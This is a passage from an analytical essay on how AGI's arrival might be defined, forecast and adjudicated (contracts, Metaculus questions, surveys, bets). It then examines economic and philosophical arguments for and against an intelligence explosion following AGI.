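
When sceptics do abandon a test that a machine has passed, they usually say that it was a poor substitute for what they cared about. They could show this for chess, because Deep Blue couldn't do anything else. Anyone who drops a test should likewise be able to name something that people who pass it can do and the machine can't. By invoking an eight-year-old, Walsh has committed himself to doing this for Astra. If he and others searched for a year and found nothing, they would have to concede or admit that no result could persuade them.

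The threshold for AGI has also dropped. Gubrud's original definition and OpenAI's charter both describe machines that could take over much of people's work. Astra meets neither standard, and neither Brockman nor Huang tried to show that it did. Musser observes that companies are now trying to remove the boundary that researchers used to redraw. A definition from someone who profits from the verdict may be sound, but someone else should check it. Aguilera Briones compares such a definition to a safety standard written by the firm it will regulate.

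### A region without an exact border

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, has compared progress towards AGI to driving towards a region with no exact border. A driver can be sure they are outside it in the morning and inside it by evening without having crossed a line. On this view, expecting a moment that everyone would recognise was a mistake, and Brockman's "maybe the previous model, maybe Astra, maybe the next" is an honest way to describe AGI's arrival.

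The comparison explains why a small improvement never seems enough to make a model AGI. If a model isn't AGI, one that does a single extra task surely isn't either, and anyone who keeps reasoning like this will never admit that AGI has arrived. Philosophers have the same puzzle about a heap of sand, which never seems to stop being a heap when it loses one grain. The reasoning is mistaken because a word without a sharp limit can still have clear cases. ELIZA clearly wasn't AGI, and a machine that could take over any job and learn it as a person does clearly would be.

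But the vague boundary of AGI explains only part of the disagreement, such as why two people with the same definition might differ by a model or two. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI came with the first large language models, while Bach thinks it hasn't come yet. They mean different things by "AGI", so making the boundary more precise wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

Brockman's interview with Stratechery opens with a case of the simpler kind. The interviewer asked whether North Dakota, where Brockman grew up, is part of the Midwest. Brockman said that it is, though some Americans would disagree. The answer matters little in conversation, but the US Census Bureau has to decide because it publishes figures for each region. It set a boundary for the Midwest that includes North Dakota.

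## Contracts, forecasts and bets that need a date

For several years OpenAI and Microsoft also needed an official threshold for AGI, because valuable rights depended on whether it had arrived. Forecasters and people who bet on its arrival need one to determine who was right.

### Microsoft's rights until AGI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that this limit meant Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI arrived.

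According to TechRadar, OpenAI alone could trigger the clause. It had a motive to do so, since declaring that AGI had arrived would free it from obligations to a powerful investor. The public definition was the one in OpenAI's charter, which is too vague to settle a contract dispute.

In December 2024 The Information reported a more exact definition, from documents OpenAI had given investors. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Microsoft therefore could not lose its rights until OpenAI could pay it in full.

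Profit is a poor sign of flexible reasoning, though it is easier to measure. Saudi Aramco made more than $100 billion in 2022 by selling oil. A machine that could do any job might earn its owner very little if competitors sold equally good ones at cost. The two companies could still have disagreed about the date, because the definition referred to the ability to generate profits, and judging that ability is partly a matter of prediction.

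In October 2025 OpenAI gave up the power to decide alone whether it had reached AGI. Under the new terms it published, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Less would also depend on the verdict, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even for models built after AGI. Its exclusive rights would still end with AGI, and its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

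The companies amended the deal again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft's licence still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude from this phrase that the AGI clause is gone.

The statements of September 2026 therefore had no contractual effect, as Brockman told reporters. They would not have been enough even under the October 2025 terms, because the panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, which Brockman declined to do. Huang's company was not a party to the agreement.

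### Two lists on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and are scored for accuracy, has two well-known questions about when AGI will arrive, each with four conditions. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is the weaker one. According to *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, a typical college-educated person could easily meet all four of its conditions.

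| Condition | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Weaker question** | |
| Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner silver prize | Disputed |
| Score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd challenge | Met on the original sentences, less clearly on harder sets |
| Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages | Met |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with under 100 hours of play | Outstanding in February |
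| **Stronger question** | |
| Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose the machine | No known result |
| Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions | No known demonstration by a general system |
| Average 90% on a 57-subject exam, with at least 75% in every subject | Average met |
| Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Probably within reach |

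For either question, a single system has to meet all four conditions. It must also be able to explain an answer or describe its progress in words, which is meant to rule out separate programs bundled together, like Muehlhauser's Kludge AI.

In September 2025 the median forecast for the weaker question was April 2027. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Ethan Mollick considered three of the four conditions met. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

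That count is generous because it combines three models, while the question requires one. GPT-3 is also a doubtful choice for the Winograd condition, since even the later GPT-4 scored below 90% on WinoGrande. Metaculus's administrators interpreted the Loebner condition as a test with well-informed judges who try to identify the machine, but the interrogators in GPT-4.5's test mostly made small talk. A late-2026 model could probably meet the Winograd and SAT conditions by itself, but someone would still have to run the Turing test properly.

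The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is difficult because a player has to climb, jump and collect keys for a long time before scoring many points. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that models can now handle that kind of exploration. But Montezuma's Revenge runs in real time, while the ARC games pause until the player moves, so a model that reasons slowly might understand Montezuma's Revenge and still move too late.

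According to the copy on the prediction site Manifold, the stronger question can resolve through a demonstration, a "confident credible statement" from a system's developers that it meets the conditions, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. Whichever happens first sets the date. Brockman's remarks would not count, because he never said that Astra met these conditions.

Meeting all four might still not satisfy many people. Traders in a tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not want to call the winning system AGI. That is a forecast of one person's opinion, but it reflects a reasonable worry that the system might have fixed skills and be unable to learn new ones.

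### "Every task" and "all occupations"

Survey researchers avoid some of these problems by describing a capability in general terms and asking experts when it will exist. Small changes in the description can greatly change their answers.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the results the following year. Some of them estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines would be able to do all occupations better and more cheaply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the combined forecasts:

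| Wording | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| All occupations | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. Slow adoption should not explain the gap, because the researchers were asked to consider only feasibility. The order of the questions may explain part of it. The group asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, and it is easier to think of obstacles to automating a surgeon's job than to automating "tasks".

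Both dates are calculated from the researchers' combined answers. For the question about tasks, half the group gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave the chances for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reaches 50% in 2047.

A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends combining the two sets of answers but expresses only moderate confidence that this is an improvement. Combining them makes sense if both wordings measure the same belief with some error. But the gap may also mean many researchers had no settled belief about the date, which averaging wouldn't fix.

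Probability estimates for the same event can depend on how the question is worded. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes a 2023 survey in which people put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X", after seeing examples of unlikely events, their estimate was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

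### 2050, if it happens this century

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more detailed definition. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The standard is fixed at how well people worked in 2025, so it does not rise as workers improve with AI. Running the system must cost at most five times as much as the human labour it replaces.

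The panel answered in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense would exist before 2100 and, assuming it would, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The phrase "assuming that it would" makes the experts' forecasts conditional on AGI arriving this century. If the chance of that is 80%, a 50% conditional chance of arrival by 2050 is only a 40% chance overall (0.8 × 0.5). The conditional chance rises to 75% by 2065, or 60% overall, so the forecasts imply that AGI becomes more likely than not sometime between 2050 and 2065. The calculation is approximate because it uses group medians.

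Panellists were also forecasting when more than half of the panel would agree that a system had met the definition, rather than directly forecasting when one would meet it. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 and a decade of argument afterwards should answer 2045. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had to reword a result from an earlier round because it had presented panellists' forecasts of each other's views as their own probabilities.

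Other forecasts from 2026 give much earlier dates, partly because they concern something else. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They mean, roughly, that an AI company forced to choose would keep its automated researchers over the best human ones. Such a system need not be better than an accountant at accounting, so the 2027 forecast is compatible with a much later date for the institute's AGI.

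Forecasts also depend on who makes them. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Anthropic's staff know more about the models than most people, but people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company.

### How the nearer forecasts did

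Many AI forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can now be scored. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd checked his own and other people's. He concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Epoch AI had already scored a set of one-year forecasts for 2025.

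| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, at the end of 2025 | 40% (median in Epoch AI's survey) | 40.7% |
| Score on OSWorld, a test of using a computer, at the end of 2025 | 60% (median in Epoch AI's survey) | 72.6% |
| Score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, August 2025) | 94% by September |
| Length of software task that models complete 80% of the time, end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most forecasters) | Over 3 hours by early May |
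| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| First famous unsolved mathematics problem that AI solves | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |

The one-year forecasts did fairly well, although the one for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. Most of the longer-range forecasts were too slow. Time-horizon forecasts could go out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists were still predicting three to four hours for the end of the year when METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

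Todd's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the Epoch respondents' median for the end of 2025, so their shorter horizon was not their only advantage. He explains that he had expected progress to slow partway back to its pre-2024 rate. He had also underestimated how much progress a small gain from a low score represents. On such tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

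Forecasts on precisely worded questions could still be badly wrong. Whether AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a foundation offered a million dollars each, is about as clear as a question can be, yet the median researcher's forecast of 2054 was off by nearly three decades. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Because the wording was clear, nobody could defend the 2054 forecast after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by redefining "solve".

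These errors are a reason to move long-range forecasts of AGI earlier, but not by the same amount. A mathematics benchmark measures one of the models' strongest abilities, while the institute's definition covers every non-physical occupation and so won't be met until machines can do the one that is hardest to automate. Most forecasters, including Todd, had also correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP by now.

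### Ten tasks and $22,000

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a public bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

- *Expected of ordinary adults:* follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; do the same with a new novel; write obituaries as good as those in the New York Times without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
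- *Expected of experts:* write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- *At the limit of what people can do:* write books worthy of a Pulitzer, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar and make Nobel-level scientific discoveries, all with little or no human help; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

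If AI can do at least eight of the tasks in their bet, Gary Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Miles Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage needs a 10 in 11 chance of winning, or about 91%, to break even on average. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

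Both men must accept the judges, who have wide discretion. They can count a task that nobody has attempted if a system could do it with about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The tasks should not require ten completely separate systems, though some tailoring is allowed. A reader on Marcus's site objected that a single legal brief without invented cases might be a fluke. The judges can ask for repeated successes, but only some of the tasks explicitly require reliability.

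No task officially counts as done yet, but by December the evidence supported counting at least one, turning proofs into a form a computer can check. OpenAI had already done this for its own proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and local smoothing. The agreed standard is success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, using mathematics already in the formal libraries or close to it. Nobody seems to have run exactly that test, but it looks easier than what the models had already done.

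The video-game task is also close, though it covers "almost any" game and ARC-AGI-3 has only small ones. The best models seem able to do the film, novel, obituary and brief tasks at least some of the time, and people will probably dispute how often the models make things up. Even good programmers would struggle to guarantee 10,000 lines of code without a bug.

Brundage needs two of the four hardest tasks even if he wins the other six. The proofs should give him one. The easiest second win may be a Nobel-level discovery, but Alpöge supplied the central analogy for the Riemann proof, so a strict judge could say it had too much human help. The judge might also decide that mathematics isn't science. If the judge rejects the proof for either reason, the bet depends on whether a machine can write a prize-worthy book or screenplay. Few people can write one, and critics often disagree about which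 works qualify.

### Conditions, judges and announcements

A list of conditions lets people agree on when AGI has arrived without agreeing on what intelligence is, but its author has to choose the conditions in advance. Metaculus's weaker list dates from 2020, when a high Winograd score still seemed to be some evidence of common sense. By 2026 a model could meet that condition without persuading anyone that it had common sense, while failure at the 1984 game Montezuma's Revenge could keep the question from resolving. Rewriting the list would bring it closer to what people mean by AGI but would be unfair to those who had already made forecasts.

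Judges suit a loose idea such as flexible reasoning better than fixed rules do, because they can ignore a trick that technically satisfies the rules and recognise an achievement nobody thought to list. But forecasters then have to predict the judges' decision as well as the machines' progress, and a different panel might choose a different year. Marcus and Brundage reduced this problem by giving their judges a list to apply.

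An announcement gives the most exact date, to the minute if it is posted on X. It can also be informative, since a developer knows its system better than outsiders do. But its value as evidence depends on the standard used, and Huang and Brockman gave none. Under the original clause, OpenAI could also have gained a great deal by announcing that it had reached AGI.

The rule for combining these methods also matters. Metaculus's stronger question accepts a demonstration, a developer's statement or a committee vote, so the easiest of the three can settle it. The October 2025 contract required both a declaration and a panel's approval, so either OpenAI or the panel could delay the verdict. Six months later the companies stopped trying to define when AGI had arrived and instead tied the payments to 2030 and the licence to 2032.

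## The argument that superintelligence follows soon after AGI

Many people care about the date of AGI because they expect superintelligence to follow within a few years, or even months. If they are right, anyone who waits for AGI before preparing for superintelligence will have little time to do so.

The argument comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good thought that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

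### Six steps and what they assume

Good's argument starts with a machine far more intelligent than people, so it doesn't explain how a machine would get from human level to that point. Chalmers (2010) supplied that explanation in *The Singularity* and looked for the assumption behind each step. The table follows his version but lists speed and breadth separately.

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
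| 1. People build a machine as intelligent as a person. | Machines can do whatever human intelligence does. |
| 2. Developers soon improve it until it surpasses the most intelligent person. | The method that produced it can be extended. |
| 3. It designs AI systems better than people can. | Its superiority includes AI research. |
| 4. Each generation designs a significantly better one. | More intelligence brings proportionally more ability to design intelligence. |
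| 5. The generations follow each other quickly. | Nothing slow, such as experiments or chip-making, holds them up. |
| 6. The result far surpasses people in nearly every kind of thinking. | Skill at designing AI goes together with other abilities. |

The second step seems to hold for current systems. Chalmers points out that some methods can't be extended. For instance, a more accurate copy of a human brain would be no more intelligent than the brain. But developers can extend machine learning by improving the learning method or training for longer, and they have done both many times.

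The third step is easy to overlook. Most adults can't do AI research, so even a million copies of a machine that only matched a typical adult in every ability would not improve AI much. The argument requires a machine at the level of good AI researchers, which is a higher standard than many definitions of AGI set.

Chalmers considers the fourth step the most crucial, and calls its assumption the proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they will add only about 21% in total, however many generations there are. Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because small differences in ability can have large effects. Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, which an average person would not have done. Chalmers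 thought an explosion was more likely to fail because people, or the machines themselves, chose not to build the next generation.

Chalmers was cautious about speed, and by "soon" he meant within decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been much bolder in 1996. He imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time. Since they run on those computers, the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. This works only if nothing but thinking takes time. If every doubling also needed a month of factory work that faster thinking couldn't shorten, the total time would be infinite.

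Yudkowsky also argues that an ordinary person and a genius are almost at the same point on a scale of intelligence that runs from a mouse through a chimpanzee to the most intelligent mind physics allows, because their brains have nearly the same size and design. An AI that moved steadily up the scale would therefore pass quickly from one to the other.

AI has moved through the range of human ability at different speeds in different fields. Chess programs were playing in amateur tournaments by 1967 but took another thirty years to beat the world champion. In mathematics, language models went from weak results on school-level problems in 2023 to results on famous open conjectures in 2026. A short distance on Yudkowsky's scale therefore doesn't guarantee that AI will cross it quickly. The time also depends on how hard people are working and how difficult the next improvement is.

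The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. An intelligence explosion requires the effort to grow faster than the difficulty. Yudkowsky similarly focuses on the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, and he calls this an open problem.

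### A growth model

Economists have a standard model of research that makes Bostrom's ratio precise. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful research a fixed set of computers can do with it. Its growth rate is:

growth rate of S = k × E^λ × S^(−β)

Here E is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become as the software gets better and the easy ideas run out.

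While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does the research, software that is twice as good lets the same computers do twice as much of it, so E is proportional to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), and each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

Suppose that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| Time taken, in months | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.25 |
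|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second doubling | 5.2 | 6 | 7.1 |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 | 6 | 12 |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 | 6 | 28.5 |
| All ten | 35 | 60 | 148 |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better. With β at 0.8 this takes just under three years, and with β at 1.25 it takes more than twelve. The first year looks much the same in both cases, so an observer might not recognise the start of an explosion.

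If β stayed at 0.8 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 46 months. That can't happen, because some improvements have a limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast. The model is therefore useful for telling whether progress would speed up, but not how far an explosion would go.

S also measures efficiency rather than intelligence. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain, might produce a much more intelligent machine, or only a thousand times as many copies of a machine no more intelligent than its makers. They would bring superintelligence only if a large part of the gain went into better thinking.

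### What past progress says about λ and β

Doublings speed up if r, which is λ divided by β, is above 1, and slow down if it is below 1. In the examples, β = 0.8 gives r = 1.25, and β = 1.25 gives r = 0.8.

During a period of steady progress, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers estimate it from historical data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that each year AI software became about 2.5 times as efficient and research staff grew about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or about 1.07.

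Tadepalli also collected earlier estimates. The last column of the table below shows the growth model's result for each central figure, again with λ at 1 and a first doubling time of six months.

| Evidence | r | Range | Months for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 123 |
| AI software, by Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 49 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 38 |
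| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 34 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include 1. Ho and Whitfill, who produced the estimate for language models, say in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

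Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for r shows how shaky such estimates are. It averages four measures of efficiency. One tracks the fall in computing needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, and on its own it would give an r of 1.36. Another comes from a study that retrained old kinds of model with and without later innovations. The study accounted for an efficiency gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of that was independent of scale. The rest came from changes that help more as training runs grow. If only the part independent of scale counts, r is about 0.1. An intelligence explosion without new hardware could not rely on ever-larger training runs, so this low figure deserves more attention than it gets as one part of an average.

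The denominator is doubtful too, because it counts only staff. Companies also gave their researchers much more computing power, which probably caused some of the progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes computing power and assumes that total research effort roughly tripled each year. With Tadepalli's efficiency figure, this would lower r to about 0.84, and the doublings would slow down.

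Tadepalli argues that an explosion requires both AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do to improve fast enough, a condition the simple model leaves out. In the simple model, enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one, so enough first-year students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. If AI becomes much more efficient but can't take over the remaining human tasks, those tasks limit the pace of research. If it takes over more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computing power has to be divided among more tasks.

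Range seems less of a problem. METR's time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining work. Efficiency was weaker than range in 80% of 200,000 simulations, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

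Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop already is, before AI does all the research. They calculate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If each point made AI research 15% more productive, those 4.5 points would roughly double the research effort, which is what the next doubling of efficiency requires. They roughly estimate that each point actually adds 9%, which would raise research effort by only about half. On that estimate, the loop is currently too weak to keep accelerating by itself, though they see signs that it is getting stronger. They also say that Good's "unquestionably" does not follow if ideas get harder to find or something else holds research up.

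### When researchers run short of computers

Computing power may be the most serious limit on AI progress other than the number of researchers. Researchers learn what works by training models and testing them. A million AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might have far more ideas than they could test.

In the growth model, a shortage of computing power limits research effort, E. Suppose β is 0.8 and research effort can't grow beyond 32 times its starting level. The first five doublings still take 23 months. After that, better software no longer adds to research effort, while ideas keep getting harder to find, so each doubling takes about 1.7 times as long as the last. All ten doublings take about 110 months instead of 35. If the limit is four times the starting level, they take about 62 years.

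The maximum speed-up depends on how well researchers can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. Above 1, enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the maximum speed-up if AI researchers were unlimited but computing power stayed fixed, assuming that the two matter equally at the start. The table restates its figures in terms of the elasticity.

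| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed of progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | About 100 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | No maximum |

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and machinery in American manufacturing is 0.7, which would limit the speed-up to about six times. Forethought doubts that manufacturing is a good guide to AI research, because AI researchers can do things that washing-machine makers can't, such as testing an idea on a small model or stopping an experiment early.

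Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by buying far more computing per employee, computing and labor are probably good substitutes. By this measure the elasticity was 2.58, which means there is no ceiling.

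But researchers learn little about a 2024 model from experiments on a 2016 one, and experiments on the latest models need more computing power every year. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for the growing size of training runs, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their theory, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, an intelligence explosion could happen only if each improvement made the next one easier to find, in which case human researchers alone would have been enough to start one.

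The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Nobody outside the companies knew how much computing went into research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. This assumption especially weakens the lower estimate, because it means the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

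Forethought has a good reply to the strictest version of the objection, that progress requires experiments at close to full size in fixed proportion to researchers. Over ten years, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments that anyone could run fell, but progress didn't slow as this version predicts. The reply doesn't show that experiments hardly matter, since companies may have made up for the loss with many more researchers. Better software also reduces the compute each small experiment needs, so the limit that compute sets may rise during an intelligence explosion.

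Forethought concludes that limited computing power probably wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion early on but might later. It gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could multiply effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill consider several possible bottlenecks and don't find overwhelming evidence for any of them.

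All this assumes a fixed number of chips. In practice, revenue from better models pays for more chips, and the total stock has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. That growth would raise the ceiling, but probably more slowly than software could improve, because factories and power stations take time to build.

### Many small innovations, or one big lead

Other critics accept that AI could speed up research but doubt that a single machine would suddenly outpace everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky about this in 2008, argues that progress mostly comes from many small innovations by different people and firms. He sees "intelligence" as a name for a large collection of useful tools and knowledge, with no central part that a machine could rewrite to become better at everything. A self-improving project would gain a little at a time, and would still do better by trading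 with the rest of the world than by working alone.

Hanson's objection is strong against the idea that one small laboratory could take over the world. It is weaker against an intelligence explosion across the whole industry, because the growth model doesn't depend on big breakthroughs. If progress consists of ten thousand small improvements, a company with a million AI researchers can look for all of them at once. Hanson's objection would then have more bearing on who benefits than on how fast AI improves.

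Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that the change would be gradual. He expected people to build AI that helps research a little, then AI that makes it twice as fast, and only later AI that makes it ten times faster. He also expected the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even this gradual change would be fast, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far faster than any on record.

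Yudkowsky usually replies that evolution produced a jump in ability, since human brains are only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans went to the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for technological ability, whereas companies are trying hard to make useful AI and will exploit each partial success. The evidence so far favours Christiano on research, where AI's contribution has grown step by step, but not yet on the economy, which is growing far more slowly than 19% a year. If research accelerated sharply inside a few companies first, superintelligence could arrive before the economic warning he predicted.

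### Diminishing returns and the outside world

François Chollet, who later created the ARC puzzles, rejected the idea in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A person's brain is useful because it comes with a human body, a language and a civilisation full of tools, and a much better brain in the same surroundings wouldn't achieve proportionally more. He noted that most people with exceptionally high IQs don't achieve anything exceptional. He also observed that science already improves its own tools, yet still needs exponentially more effort to keep progressing at a steady pace.

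Chollet is probably right that a brilliant mind alone on an island would achieve little. But an AI researcher in a data centre already has what its work requires, including the code, the published papers and other copies of itself. Its surroundings would limit it more in fields like medicine, where it would have to wait for patients to respond to treatment. Chollet's point about science is the proportionality thesis again, which a later critic developed in detail.

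The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that people who expect an intelligence explosion assume sustained rapid growth without good evidence, although research usually becomes less productive over time. For example, doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that a machine's intelligence may grow much more slowly than the hardware and software that support it.

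The chip example supports Thorstad's conclusion less than it seems to. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times. Each doubling of effort went with nearly five doublings of density, so if chips could have done the research themselves, progress would have sped up despite the diminishing returns. The growth model already has β above zero, meaning that ideas get harder to find, and the dispute is over whether they get harder faster than research effort grows. Thorstad's doubt about intelligence is harder to answer, because the published values of r measure efficiency rather than intelligence.

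Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to matter a great deal but to spread slowly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Adoption depends on how fast people, companies and laws can change, and for electricity those changes took decades.

Slow adoption wouldn't prevent superintelligence from existing, since a machine could be far more intelligent than any human while hospitals were still deciding whether to use it. The argument for an intelligence explosion requires rapid adoption only inside AI companies, which have strong reasons to move quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between what AI can do, whether people use it and how much society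 changes as a result.

But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that developers often learn what a system lacks only by putting it to use, as with self-driving cars. If so, slow adoption would slow the technology's development. The delay would affect some abilities more than others, because a computer can check whether a program runs faster but not whether a manager handled a dispute well.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible result in which AI rapidly gets better at improving AI, and at mathematics and programming, while its other abilities improve at an ordinary pace. This would be an explosion in the growth model's sense, but it wouldn't produce superintelligence, because the sixth step would fail. Chalmers had the same worry about programming ability. He hoped that a machine very good at design could at least design others with the abilities it lacked, though such a machine might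 still need data that only slow experience can provide.

### The step is as long as the definition makes it

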